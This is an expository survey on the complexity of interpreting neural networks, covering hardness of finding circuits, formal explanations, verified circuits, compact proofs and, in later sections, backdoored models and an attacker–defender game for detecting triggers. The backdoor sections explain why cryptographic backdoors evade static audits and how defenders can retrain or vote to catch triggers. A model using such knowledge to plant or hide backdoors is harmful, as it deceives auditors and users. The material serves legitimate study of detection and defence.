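The difference between NP-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete matters in practice because researchers can translate any NP-complete problem into satisfiability and run a SAT solver, a program that often handles large formulas well despite the hard worst case. This works for local sufficient circuits, but the problem for global ones has no efficient translation into a single satisfiability problem unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal.

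Adolfi and colleagues studied the problem of counting sufficient circuits because a network with many of them might be easier to search, since even a crude method could find one by chance. But counting them is intractable too.

### Where the hardness comes from

The proof for local sufficient circuits starts from the clique problem, which is NP-hard. Given a set of points with lines joining some pairs, the problem is to decide whether there are k points that are all joined to one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the points and lines into a network with four layers: one input neuron, a neuron for each point, a neuron for each line, and one output neuron. All the nonzero weights are 1.

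An example with k = 3 has five points, A to E, and lines AB, AC, BC, CD and DE. On input 1, every point neuron outputs 1. Each line neuron has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 only if the neurons for both its ends are active. The output neuron has a bias of −2 and outputs 1 if its total is positive, which requires at least three active line neurons. In the full network, all five line neurons are active, so the total is 5 − 2 = 3 and the output is 1.

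A sufficient circuit of at most eight of the twelve neurons must include the input and output neurons, which leaves at most six others. At least three must be line neurons, so at most three can be point neurons. Three lines with only three endpoints between them form a triangle, and the only triangle in the drawing is ABC. The circuit therefore consists of the input and output neurons plus the neurons for A, B, C, AB, AC and BC, so finding the circuit also finds the triangle.

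Finding a triangle is easy, but the same construction works for any graph and any clique size k. An efficient method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit would therefore also find large cliques efficiently, which would mean P equals NP.

The example also shows why the problem stays hard for simple networks, since its network has only four layers, a single input and no weight larger than 1. Asking only for small circuits doesn't seem to help either. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved efficiently whenever a chosen quantity, such as circuit size, stays small. Finding sufficient circuits is W[1]-hard for circuit size, depth, or both together, which means it is not fixed-parameter tractable if the clique problem is as hard as researchers believe. Limiting depth and width together does help, but only because it limits the size of the whole network.

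This network outputs its input, which is either 0 or 1. The only difficulty is choosing which neurons to keep. So the theorem shows that the smallest circuit can be infeasible to find even when the network's behaviour is obvious, which is weaker than showing that the behaviour is infeasible to understand.

The global result uses a different construction. It starts from a logic formula that joins many alternatives with OR and is true whatever the values of its variables. The task is to decide whether some k of the alternatives would be enough to keep the formula always true. Adolfi and colleagues build a network in which a small global circuit corresponds to a choice of k alternatives. The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because a solver has to search through the possible choices and, to confirm any one of them, consider every assignment of values to the variables.

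### Approximate answers

A researcher might settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest, or for a method that usually works. Adolfi and colleagues considered five kinds of approximation, and proved that none is possible for any of the four kinds of circuit, under standard assumptions:

- The circuit is at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.
- The circuit's size is within any chosen percentage of the smallest, with more computing time for a smaller percentage.
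- The method is always fast, and correct on all but a small number of inputs.
- The method is always fast, and correct with high probability on each input.
- The method is always correct, and fast with high probability.

These results do not rule out some weaker methods. Showing that no method can find circuits within any chosen percentage of the smallest size does not by itself exclude a method whose circuits are never more than twice that size. The third result excludes methods that fail on only a small number of problems, but not those that fail on a small fraction of them. A method that fails on one network in a thousand could still exist, so the result does not establish average-case hardness.

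All five concern the size of the circuit or the reliability of the method. The circuit's output must still match the network's exactly. Practitioners often accept a close match, and Adolfi and colleagues list this kind of approximation as future work.

### Circuits that pass their tests and fail elsewhere

Researchers usually test a circuit on a dataset. Sometimes the circuit matches the network there but behaves differently on other inputs, which is known as an interpretability illusion. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between local and global queries partly explains such failures. They give the example of a well-known program that removes components one at a time, as long as this has little effect on the network's behaviour. The program runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It tends to find what they call quasi-minimal circuits, which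 meet a weaker standard and need not match the network on every input.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined circuits that a standard method had selected by comparing their outputs with the network's on sampled images. They showed that even infinitesimal changes to those images could make a circuit disagree with the network.

The complexity gap can only be part of the explanation, since tests on a finite dataset couldn't confirm a global claim even if global circuits were easy to find. Because of the theorem, researchers also can't expect to solve the problem with a search program that efficiently finds the smallest global circuit in every network. They would need experiments, rather than the theorem, to learn how often circuits fail outside their test data.

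### When explaining every input is easier

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) found that, for sufficient reasons, whether explaining a model's behaviour on all inputs is harder than explaining one decision depends on the model. They define a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the output for every input. The table gives the complexity of finding the smallest such set.

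| Model | For one input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptrons | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For multilayer perceptrons, the global question is easier than the local one, which is the reverse of the result for sufficient circuits. To see why, suppose a model has three features, outputs 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and ignores x₃. For the input (0, 0, 1), either x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0 is enough to settle the output, so there are two minimal reasons. With n features, there can be exponentially many, on the order of 2ⁿ/√n. But the model's only minimal global reason is x₁ and x₂ together.

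Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, consisting of every feature that can ever affect the output. A researcher can find it by checking each feature separately, without searching through combinations. Each check is still computationally hard when the model is a neural network, but there is only one per feature, and a verification program can run them. Circuits lack this advantage because a network can have several minimal ones. For example, if it contains two copies of the same mechanism, either may be enough.

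Other queries are easier to answer for one input than for every input. A feature is necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason includes it. For one input, this is easy to check even in a neural network, because it is true exactly when flipping that feature alone changes the output. Checking that a feature is necessary for every input is coNP-complete.

A global sufficient reason may not explain much, though. In a large network, almost every feature probably affects the output for some input, so the reason would include almost all of them. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) address this in *Unifying Formal Explanations* with a probabilistic version, where a set of features counts as a reason if knowing their values determines the output with at least some chosen probability, such as 95%. The global version averages this probability over all inputs.

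Adding a feature to a local explanation, which covers a single input, can make it worse. Suppose a model outputs 1 unless x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and all four inputs are equally likely. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. With neither feature known, the chance of that output is 75%. Learning that x₁ is 1 lowers the chance to 50%, and learning x₂ as well raises it to 100%. Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature never lowers the global average, which is the chance of matching the model's output averaged over all inputs. In this example, adding x₁ raises that average from 62.5% to 75%.

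A simple procedure therefore works in the global case. It starts with all the features and removes them one at a time until any further removal would take the average below the target. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the procedure runs in polynomial time for any model that is efficient to run. The corresponding local problem remains NP-hard for neural networks. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a local explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest one, even when the dataset contains a single example.

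The efficient method gives its guarantee only for the dataset. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which features a model normally relies on. But an auditor looking for a rare trigger wouldn't learn much, because the trigger is unlikely to be in the data.

### Explanations restricted to realistic inputs

The strict definition of a sufficient reason also requires it to hold for inputs the model was never meant to classify. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a decision tree that classifies small images as 0 or 1. A few pixels may be enough to identify a 0 among images of these two digits. But they are not a sufficient reason if any way of filling in the other pixels, even one that produces a cat or a meaningless pattern, makes the tree answer 1.

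Considering only realistic images would remedy this, but it requires a second model to recognise them. That may be much harder than telling 0 from 1, so the second model will often be a neural network. Amir and colleagues prove that explaining the first model on realistic images is then as hard as explaining the neural network. Finding the minimum change for a decision tree goes from P to NP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron goes from P to Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

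Their proof uses a trivial classifier. Suppose it outputs 1 for one particular image and 0 for all others. Finding the smallest realistic change to that image that alters the output then means finding the nearest other image that the second model accepts, so all the difficulty comes from the second model.

Finding the minimum change is NP-complete even when the classifier and the model that recognises realistic inputs are both perceptrons, although it is easy for either one alone. One perceptron can accept an input only if the chosen numbers add up to at least some target, and the other only if they add up to at most the target. Deciding whether any input satisfies both then means deciding whether some of the numbers add up to exactly the target, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

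Restricting attention to realistic inputs doesn't move explanation questions about neural networks into a higher complexity class, because one network can efficiently combine the classifier and the second model that identifies realistic inputs. The restriction doesn't make the questions easier in the worst case either. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that the second model only approximates what is realistic and that their analysis covers the worst case.

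### Models made of simple parts

An ensemble combines the votes of several models, as a random forest does with decision trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) showed in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that an ensemble of easily explained models is not, in general, easy to explain. For ensembles of decision trees or of linear models, finding the minimum change is NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the same as for multilayer perceptrons. This makes sense for linear models, since a vote among them is in effect a network with one hidden layer.

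Explanation queries about an ensemble remain hard even when no model in it exceeds some constant size. Several kinds of explanation become efficient to compute when the ensemble has only a few decision trees, but ensembles of linear models are intractable even with two. Someone who understands every part of a model may therefore still be unable to explain what the parts do together.

### Whether these are the right questions

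A practitioner might object that nobody needs the smallest circuit. Researchers are usually content with a fairly small one that roughly reproduces the behaviour and teaches them something. They also often work with units larger than neurons, such as attention heads, which move information between words in a transformer.

Adolfi and colleagues answer that their queries formalise standards that interpretability researchers already use. Researchers want circuits to be faithful (to behave like the network), complete (to leave out nothing that matters) and minimal (to contain nothing superfluous). Practitioners have called it arbitrary to remove neurons by setting them to zero, so Adolfi and colleagues also analysed patching and found it hard too. Multilayer perceptrons are also components of transformers, so the results bear on the search for circuits of neurons in language models.

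They also say the results "should not paralyze" attempts to interpret networks, and recommend looking for restricted or relaxed queries that are still useful, some of which they prove can be answered efficiently. They accept that real trained networks could in principle have a structure that makes the hard queries easy, but think the evidence so far is against this.

This answers only part of the objection. The standards do come from the field, but the proofs require exact agreement and treat each neuron as a separate unit. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying queries with approximate outputs and larger units. Their existing theorems don't rule out an efficient way of finding a rough circuit made of larger components. The clique example also shows that someone can fail to find the smallest circuit and still understand the network.

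The objection matters less for audits. Whether any input makes a model produce a certain output is already a precise question, and confirming that none does is coNP-complete. An auditor who needs that confirmation can't rely on a rough answer based on typical inputs.

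## The reply that easier questions with guarantees are enough

A hardness result applies to one precisely stated question, and a slightly different question may be easy. Adolfi and colleagues therefore suggest starting from what someone wants to do with an explanation, then looking for a question that serves that purpose and that an efficient method can answer. On this view, a researcher who can't find the smallest circuit should settle for one with a weaker property that is guaranteed.

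Some useful questions are already easy to answer. One is which neurons respond to a concept, meaning their activations exceed a threshold on every picture in one list, such as pictures of dogs, and stay below it on every picture in another. A researcher can answer this by running the network on each picture and reading the activations. Checking circuit robustness (whether the output stays the same when any k neurons are removed from a given set) is also feasible if the set is small, since ten neurons, for example, have only 1,024 subsets.

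### Quasi-minimal circuits

For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues propose a substitute that they call a quasi-minimal circuit. In a minimal circuit every neuron is a breaking point, meaning that the circuit stops reproducing the network's output if a researcher removes it. A quasi-minimal circuit needs only one known breaking point. For a network M and an input x, the task is to find a circuit C and a neuron v in C such that

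C(x) = M(x), but (C without v)(x) ≠ M(x)

A binary search quickly finds a circuit that preserves the network's output but contains a breaking point, a neuron whose removal destroys that output. Suppose a researcher lists a network's 1,000 neurons in some order. Removing none of them preserves the output and removing all of them destroys it, so for some number j, removing the first j neurons preserves the output and removing one more destroys it. The search starts by removing the first 500 neurons. If the output survives, the search continues in the second half of the list, and otherwise in the first half. After about ten such steps, the search has narrowed the list to one neuron. This is the breaking point, and the circuit consists of that neuron and every neuron after it. The output may be lost and recovered several times along the list, but the search needs to find only one place where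 it is lost.

Each step runs the remaining neurons on one input, so the search takes polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues describe a similar search for patched circuits, which transfer a behaviour from one input to another.

This guarantee has considerable limits. The circuit may be almost as large as the network, and all but one of its neurons may be superfluous. The result depends on the order of the list, although a researcher can use weights and gradients to choose an order that tends to give smaller circuits. The breaking point is known to matter only inside the circuit, because the full network may contain a backup that takes over when that neuron is removed. Finally, the guarantee is local, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method can find a quasi-minimal circuit that matches the network on every input.

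Adolfi and colleagues suspect that the well-known program that removes components one at a time has been solving this easier problem. It reaches a quasi-minimal circuit the first time it keeps a component, because that component is a breaking point. This would explain why such programs return circuits with unnecessary parts and why their results vary between tasks and settings.

Their argument from running time is suggestive but not conclusive, since a fast program might still find the smallest circuit in the networks people study. Tests of published circuits partly support the suspicion. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six circuits for how well they preserved the model's behaviour, how localised that behaviour was, and whether the circuit was minimal. Circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model met the ideal criteria, while those discovered in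 trained transformers met them to varying degrees. Passing the usual tests may also be weak evidence, since Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can count as faithful, complete and minimal under a standard set of definitions while containing a smaller circuit that also does.

### One network, four answers

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four notions of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six nodes. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its output is the XOR (written ⊕) of all six nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

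- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is a selection of nodes, and it is faithful if the XOR of those nodes equals x₂ for all four inputs.

| Notion | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one node is a breaking point | all six nodes |
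| Locally minimal | Every node is a breaking point | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ leaves an output of 0 whatever the inputs. But v₆ does nothing, so the network isn't locally minimal. (Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes as their quasi-minimal example, but those also happen to be locally minimal.)

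In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing any one node changes the output, so all three look essential. But v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other, and removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful alone. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ cannot be reduced this way, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂ and neither node is enough without the other. It is still twice as large as the smallest circuit, v₁ alone, and shares no node with it.

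The binary search's result depends heavily on the order in which it removes nodes. If it starts from v₁, it stops after two checks and returns the entire network. If it starts from v₆, it also stops after two checks but returns only v₁, v₂ and v₃.

Stronger guarantees require more checks of whether a circuit is faithful. The table compares four searches on a network of n components and on one with 72, the most in Hadad and colleagues' experiments.

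| Search | Checks needed | With 72 components | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log₂ n | 7 | a quasi-minimal circuit |
| One pass, trying each component once | n | 72 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated passes until nothing changes | at most n(n + 1)/2 | 2,628 | a locally minimal circuit |
| Every possible circuit | 2ⁿ | about 5 × 10²¹ | a cardinally minimal circuit |

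None of the first three guarantees a subset-minimal circuit, because they never test removing a pair of components that cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass is enough if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network violates this condition, since v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

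They also give a condition that ensures monotonicity. The circuit must match the network on every input in a region, for all values that the removed components could take somewhere in that region or a larger one. Any combination of component values from different inputs in the larger region must also occur together on a single input there. This second requirement is hard to meet because the activations in a network usually depend on one another.

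Monotonicity also makes it easier to find the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network makes the network unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. Finding that collection is NP-hard, but existing solvers can often do it. If a researcher lists only the small blocking sets, the method still gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, which shows how much larger than the smallest circuit the result of a faster search could be.

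The choice between these notions matters because researchers seldom have a correct answer to compare with. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. They also show that the effect of changing one connection can depend on another connection into the same component. Scoring connections one at a time can therefore mislead, as it does with v₂ and v₃.

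### Certifying a circuit over a region

The searches above are measured only by how many checks they make. The amount of computation each check takes, and what it establishes, depend on the inputs it covers. Hadad and colleagues check the circuit with a neural network verifier instead of running it on a few images. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a continuous region produces a forbidden output.

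Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give a small example of such a proof in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Their network has three inputs and assigns the input (0, 1, 1) to class 2. To find out whether the last two inputs settle that decision, they fix both at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron has weights 2, 2 and 1, so its value lies between 0 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Carrying such ranges forward through the network puts the score for class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 therefore wins for every value of the first input in that range, including values nobody has tested, so the last two inputs do settle the decision.

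If the two ranges had overlapped, the calculation would have been inconclusive, because ranges computed this way can be wider than the true ones. Stronger verifiers compute tighter bounds and, where those are still too loose, split the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off. Verification remains NP-hard, so the method relies on verifiers doing better in practice than in the worst case.

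To certify a circuit, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of it beside the full network and feed both the same input. The verifier then checks whether any input in the region makes the two scores for the correct class differ by more than a set tolerance. Their search removes a component only if the verifier proves that the circuit without it stays within that tolerance throughout the region.

They tested this on four image networks that verification researchers commonly use. The circuits' components were neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. A filter scans the image for one pattern. Each circuit had to match its network in small neighbourhoods around three images. They also ran the same search using only the images themselves, then used the verifier to count how many of the resulting circuits matched their networks across the neighbourhoods.

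| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held up | Size of certified circuit | Time to find certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Objects and animals | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

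Sizes and times are averages, and the percentages leave out cases the verifier couldn't resolve in time, which were at most 5% for each network. All the certified circuits hold up by construction, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Sampling was much faster, taking less than half a second per circuit, but its circuits were much less reliable.

Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits that keep working when the removed components take any values that nearby inputs could produce. Circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their averages passed this test in 33% to 63% of the cases that the verifier settled. For the network trained on objects and animals, the verifier failed to settle 31% of cases, and finding a certified circuit took about 90 minutes.

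The networks are tiny by current standards. The one for digits has 10,479 parameters and is right about 95% of the time. The neighbourhoods are also small, since no pixel value in the digit images could change by more than 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and the search took 28 minutes. A circuit certified for a wider region may therefore be hardly simpler than the network.

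For the digit network, they also computed lower bounds on circuit size from blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. Some circuits from the single-pass search matched the bound, which proves that no smaller circuit would have met the same standard.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the computation needed for similar guarantees about input features by merging neurons that behave alike. They build the smaller network so that any set of features that provably determines its decision also determines the original network's decision. If the set is too large to be useful, they restore some neurons and try again. They still describe scalability as a major challenge.

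### Short proofs about a whole model

An explanation can also help prove something about a model's behaviour on all its inputs. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single layer with one attention head and no other hidden neurons. The researchers then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

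The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models operate. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

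One of their proofs uses the model's split into a part that directs attention, a part that copies, and a direct path from input to output. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three distinct numbers each, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation take about two million operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70.2%.

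These results suggest a way to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for mechanistic explanations found by any method. A researcher turns the explanation into a proof of a bound on the model's performance, then checks how short the proof is and how close the bound is to the true performance. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations tended to give tighter bounds.

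The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors. The part of the model that directs attention is a product of several matrices, and one pattern in this product is about 600 times stronger than the next, so an explanation can ignore everything else with little loss. But multiplying the matrices out takes a lot of computation. A proof can avoid that step by simplifying each matrix separately, but each simplification leaves a small error, and the proof must allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guaranteed accuracy trivial.

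The errors didn't actually reinforce one another, but Gross and colleagues couldn't show this without multiplying the matrices out. They partly avoided the problem by simplifying the product as a whole, without computing it in full, and bounding the remaining error with an approximation that was quick to compute. Their best proof of this kind guaranteed an average accuracy of 67.5%. They suspect the problem will recur in networks with many layers.

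The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, went further. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal because a proof must bound every interaction between parts, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. ARC prefers estimates that assume no such interactions until someone points them out. The experiment covers one toy task, so it doesn't establish that proofs are hopeless at scale, but the bounds did loosen quickly even in a one-layer model.

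### A circuit in a larger transformer

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gives guarantees for a circuit in a model about the size of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The circuit's task was to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation.

Somani first looked for circuits in the trained model and tested them on new prompts. The circuits nearly matched the required behaviour but kept missing a few cases. In the last round, a quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. A circuit for the very similar task of closing brackets was right on all 512, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

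Somani therefore built a circuit that a solver could check. The model already used attention and activation functions that are easier to express in logic than the usual ones. Further training made it possible to remove the normalisation steps, which rescale activations, with almost no loss in performance. Somani then replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs that choose which words to attend to based on their identities and positions. Finally, Somani adjusted the weights through which those heads read and write information and froze the rest of the model, so that the adjustment couldn't create a new route around the programs.

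One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary. The final circuit has three connections, running from the input through one block of ordinary neurons and one program-driven head to the output. For 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark, Somani proved that:

- the circuit always chooses the same mark as a simple reference program;
- changing the irrelevant content of a prompt within this set never changes the choice;
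- each connection is necessary, since removing it changes the choice for 640 of the prompts;
- the choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each of the values from which the model computes its output.

The checks took 66.61 seconds in total. With an earlier encoding, just setting up the problem for one prompt had taken about 494 seconds. Most of the speedup came from calculating each prompt's result in exact fractions beforehand, which left the solver with simple comparisons.

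Somani notes that the proofs cover only the listed prompts and the choice between two marks, and that they apply to the modified model. The solver also found an artificial input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Anyone could check the choices on 1,280 prompts by running the circuit, so the solver's main contribution is the last guarantee, which covers a continuous range of changes.

A more important limit for an auditor is that even a complete proof about the three-connection circuit leaves open how the rest of the model behaves. Before the final adjustment, Somani disabled both selected heads, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. It already had another way of doing the task, and the frozen weights preserve it.

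### Rare behaviour

An auditor looking for a backdoor doesn't know which input triggers it. The certificates of Hadad and colleagues cover the neighbourhoods of a few chosen images, and adding a trigger as simple as a white patch in one corner would usually move an image outside them. The certificates also show only that a circuit matches its network, so if the network misbehaves somewhere in a certified neighbourhood, the circuit does too.

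A proof of accuracy accounts for every input but bounds only average performance. In the task that Gross and colleagues studied, a model that failed on a single trigger input would lose about six millionths of a percentage point of accuracy, and a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 800,000 failures. Their method also works with other performance measures and input distributions, so an auditor could ask for a bound on a narrower set of dangerous inputs, but would first have to specify that set.

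The reply works better when someone can say in advance which inputs matter, as with a component that only receives readings within a known range. It also suits researchers who want to test an explanation of ordinary behaviour. For them, a certificate is clearly better than sampling, since most of the circuits that sampling produced failed a stricter check.

Another advantage of verification over testing is that a sound verifier never certifies a region that contains a violation. In the loan classifier of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trigger is a small change to an ordinary application. If a verifier proved that no small change to one application could alter the decision, there would be no trigger near that application. Cryptography limits how often this can help, since no efficient procedure can find the triggers in their construction without the key. The verifier would probably run out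 of time on such a model, but it may also do so on a model without a backdoor, so a timeout would not reveal the backdoor. A certificate would also cover only one application, so the bank would need a new one for each application it received.

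## The reply that hidden behaviour can be caught or removed without being found

The undetectability theorems limit static detection, where an auditor judges a model from its description alone. The model's operator can instead try dynamic detection, where they judge each input, including any trigger, as it arrives. The operator can also process the model's answers so that any backdoor no longer affects them. On this view, safety doesn't require explaining the weights or even knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

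### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines dynamic detection as a game involving a class of functions that take n bits as input and output 0 or 1, such as all networks of a certain shape.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
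2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. The two functions must differ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the pair, and wins by accepting the first kind or rejecting the second.

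The defender gets the function's full description and can draw random inputs and see the function's output on each. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

The attacker can rewrite the function completely, so the game covers more than tampering with training data. The only significant restriction is that the attack must work for a random trigger. Without it, an attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Either function could equally well be the original, so the defender could not tell whether it had been given the original or the backdoored one.

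It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger. Suppose the class consists of functions that output 1 on exactly one of about a million inputs, all equally likely. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose the f whose single 1 is at the trigger, then an f* whose single 1 is at another random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function with a single 1 somewhere and an unrelated random input, so no method could beat guessing.

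Under the actual rules, f is chosen before the random trigger, so the trigger is almost certainly not the one input where f outputs 1. The only function in the class that differs from f on the trigger is then the one that outputs 1 there. The defender therefore wins almost every time by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

### Retraining and voting

How well a defender can do depends on how varied the class is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. In the example above it is 1, since no function outputs 1 on two inputs. For neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ARC's commentary on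 its paper.

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always if the disagreement rate ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension).

To win, the defender trains a new function to imitate the suspect one on random inputs, then compares their outputs on the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the copies disagree with the suspect function.

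Suppose the original and backdoored functions differ on one input in a million, the VC dimension is 100, and each copy is trained on 10,000 random inputs. The chance that those inputs include any on which the functions differ is at most 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1%. When they include none, the copy learns from the same data that the original function would have supplied, so it imitates the original.

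The copy may still be wrong on the trigger. With this many samples, the best prediction method errs on a random input at most about 1% of the time. This rate applies to the trigger only because the trigger was picked at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could look for an input that the copies tend to get wrong.

Voting reduces the risk of sampling a disagreement more than the risk of a prediction error. The samples are independent, so with 101 copies the chance that a quarter of them sample a disagreement is below one in 10,000. Prediction errors may coincide, since some inputs could be hard for every copy. Allowing for that, the defender wrongly rejects the original function at most about 2% of the time and wrongly accepts the backdoored one at most about 4% of the time, so it wins at least about 97% of games.

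Larger samples produce better copies but are more likely to include disagreements. Christiano and colleagues choose a size that gives each sample about a one-in-five chance of including one (200,000 inputs in this example), and compensate with more votes. In general, they guarantee a win probability of at least 1 − 15 × VC dimension × ε, which is 99.85% here.

If the VC dimension were a million, a defender facing the same disagreement rate could do little better than guess. The attacker could concentrate the distribution on a shattered set of inputs and flip the output only on the trigger. The class contains every pattern of outputs on that set, so the altered pattern would look as plausible as the original.

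Winning the game is also easier than running a useful monitor. Half of the game's inputs are triggers, whereas almost all inputs to a deployed model are ordinary. With a false alarm rate of 2%, an operator handling a million requests would wrongly flag 20,000 of them.

Instead of retraining, the defender can draw a random function from the class, favouring those that rarely disagree with the suspect one, and check whether the two give the same output. This needs only one draw and does almost as well as retraining. Both methods replace an unusual function with a similar but more typical one, which statisticians call regularisation.

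### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method behind the theorem takes exponential time, which is too long for a realistic defender. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method wins with any desired confidence once ε is below some inverse polynomial.

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random labelled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the copies.

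The converse fails, at least when programs can consult a shared table of random bits. No efficient algorithm can learn a class of 2ⁿ functions that each read their outputs from a different part of the table. But any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoored function, and the defender can accept every function.

That example makes defence trivial, so Christiano and colleagues modify it by allowing each function one exception, a single input with its own stored output. The attacker can always use the exception as a backdoor, but the defender can read the function's description and check whether the input is the exception. They conjecture that a similar example exists without the random table if one-way functions exist. They don't know of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

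Decision trees come closer to a natural example, because defending them is faster than learning them. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to run the tree once and count the different variables it tests.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects whenever the path tests 17 or more variables. A random input reaches a given leaf that deep with probability at most 1/2¹⁷, so the chance of reaching any such leaf in an honest tree is below 0.8%.

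Suppose the original and backdoored trees both reached their answers on the trigger within 16 tests. At least one input in 2³², or about four billion, would then follow both paths, and the trees would disagree on all of those inputs. If the attacker is limited to one disagreement in ten billion, the two paths can't both be this short. The original path is almost always short, so the backdoored path must then be long, and the defender rejects the trigger.

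Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function computed its answer, whereas retraining needs only the function's outputs. The depth check therefore does involve reading the model, but only the part that handled one input.

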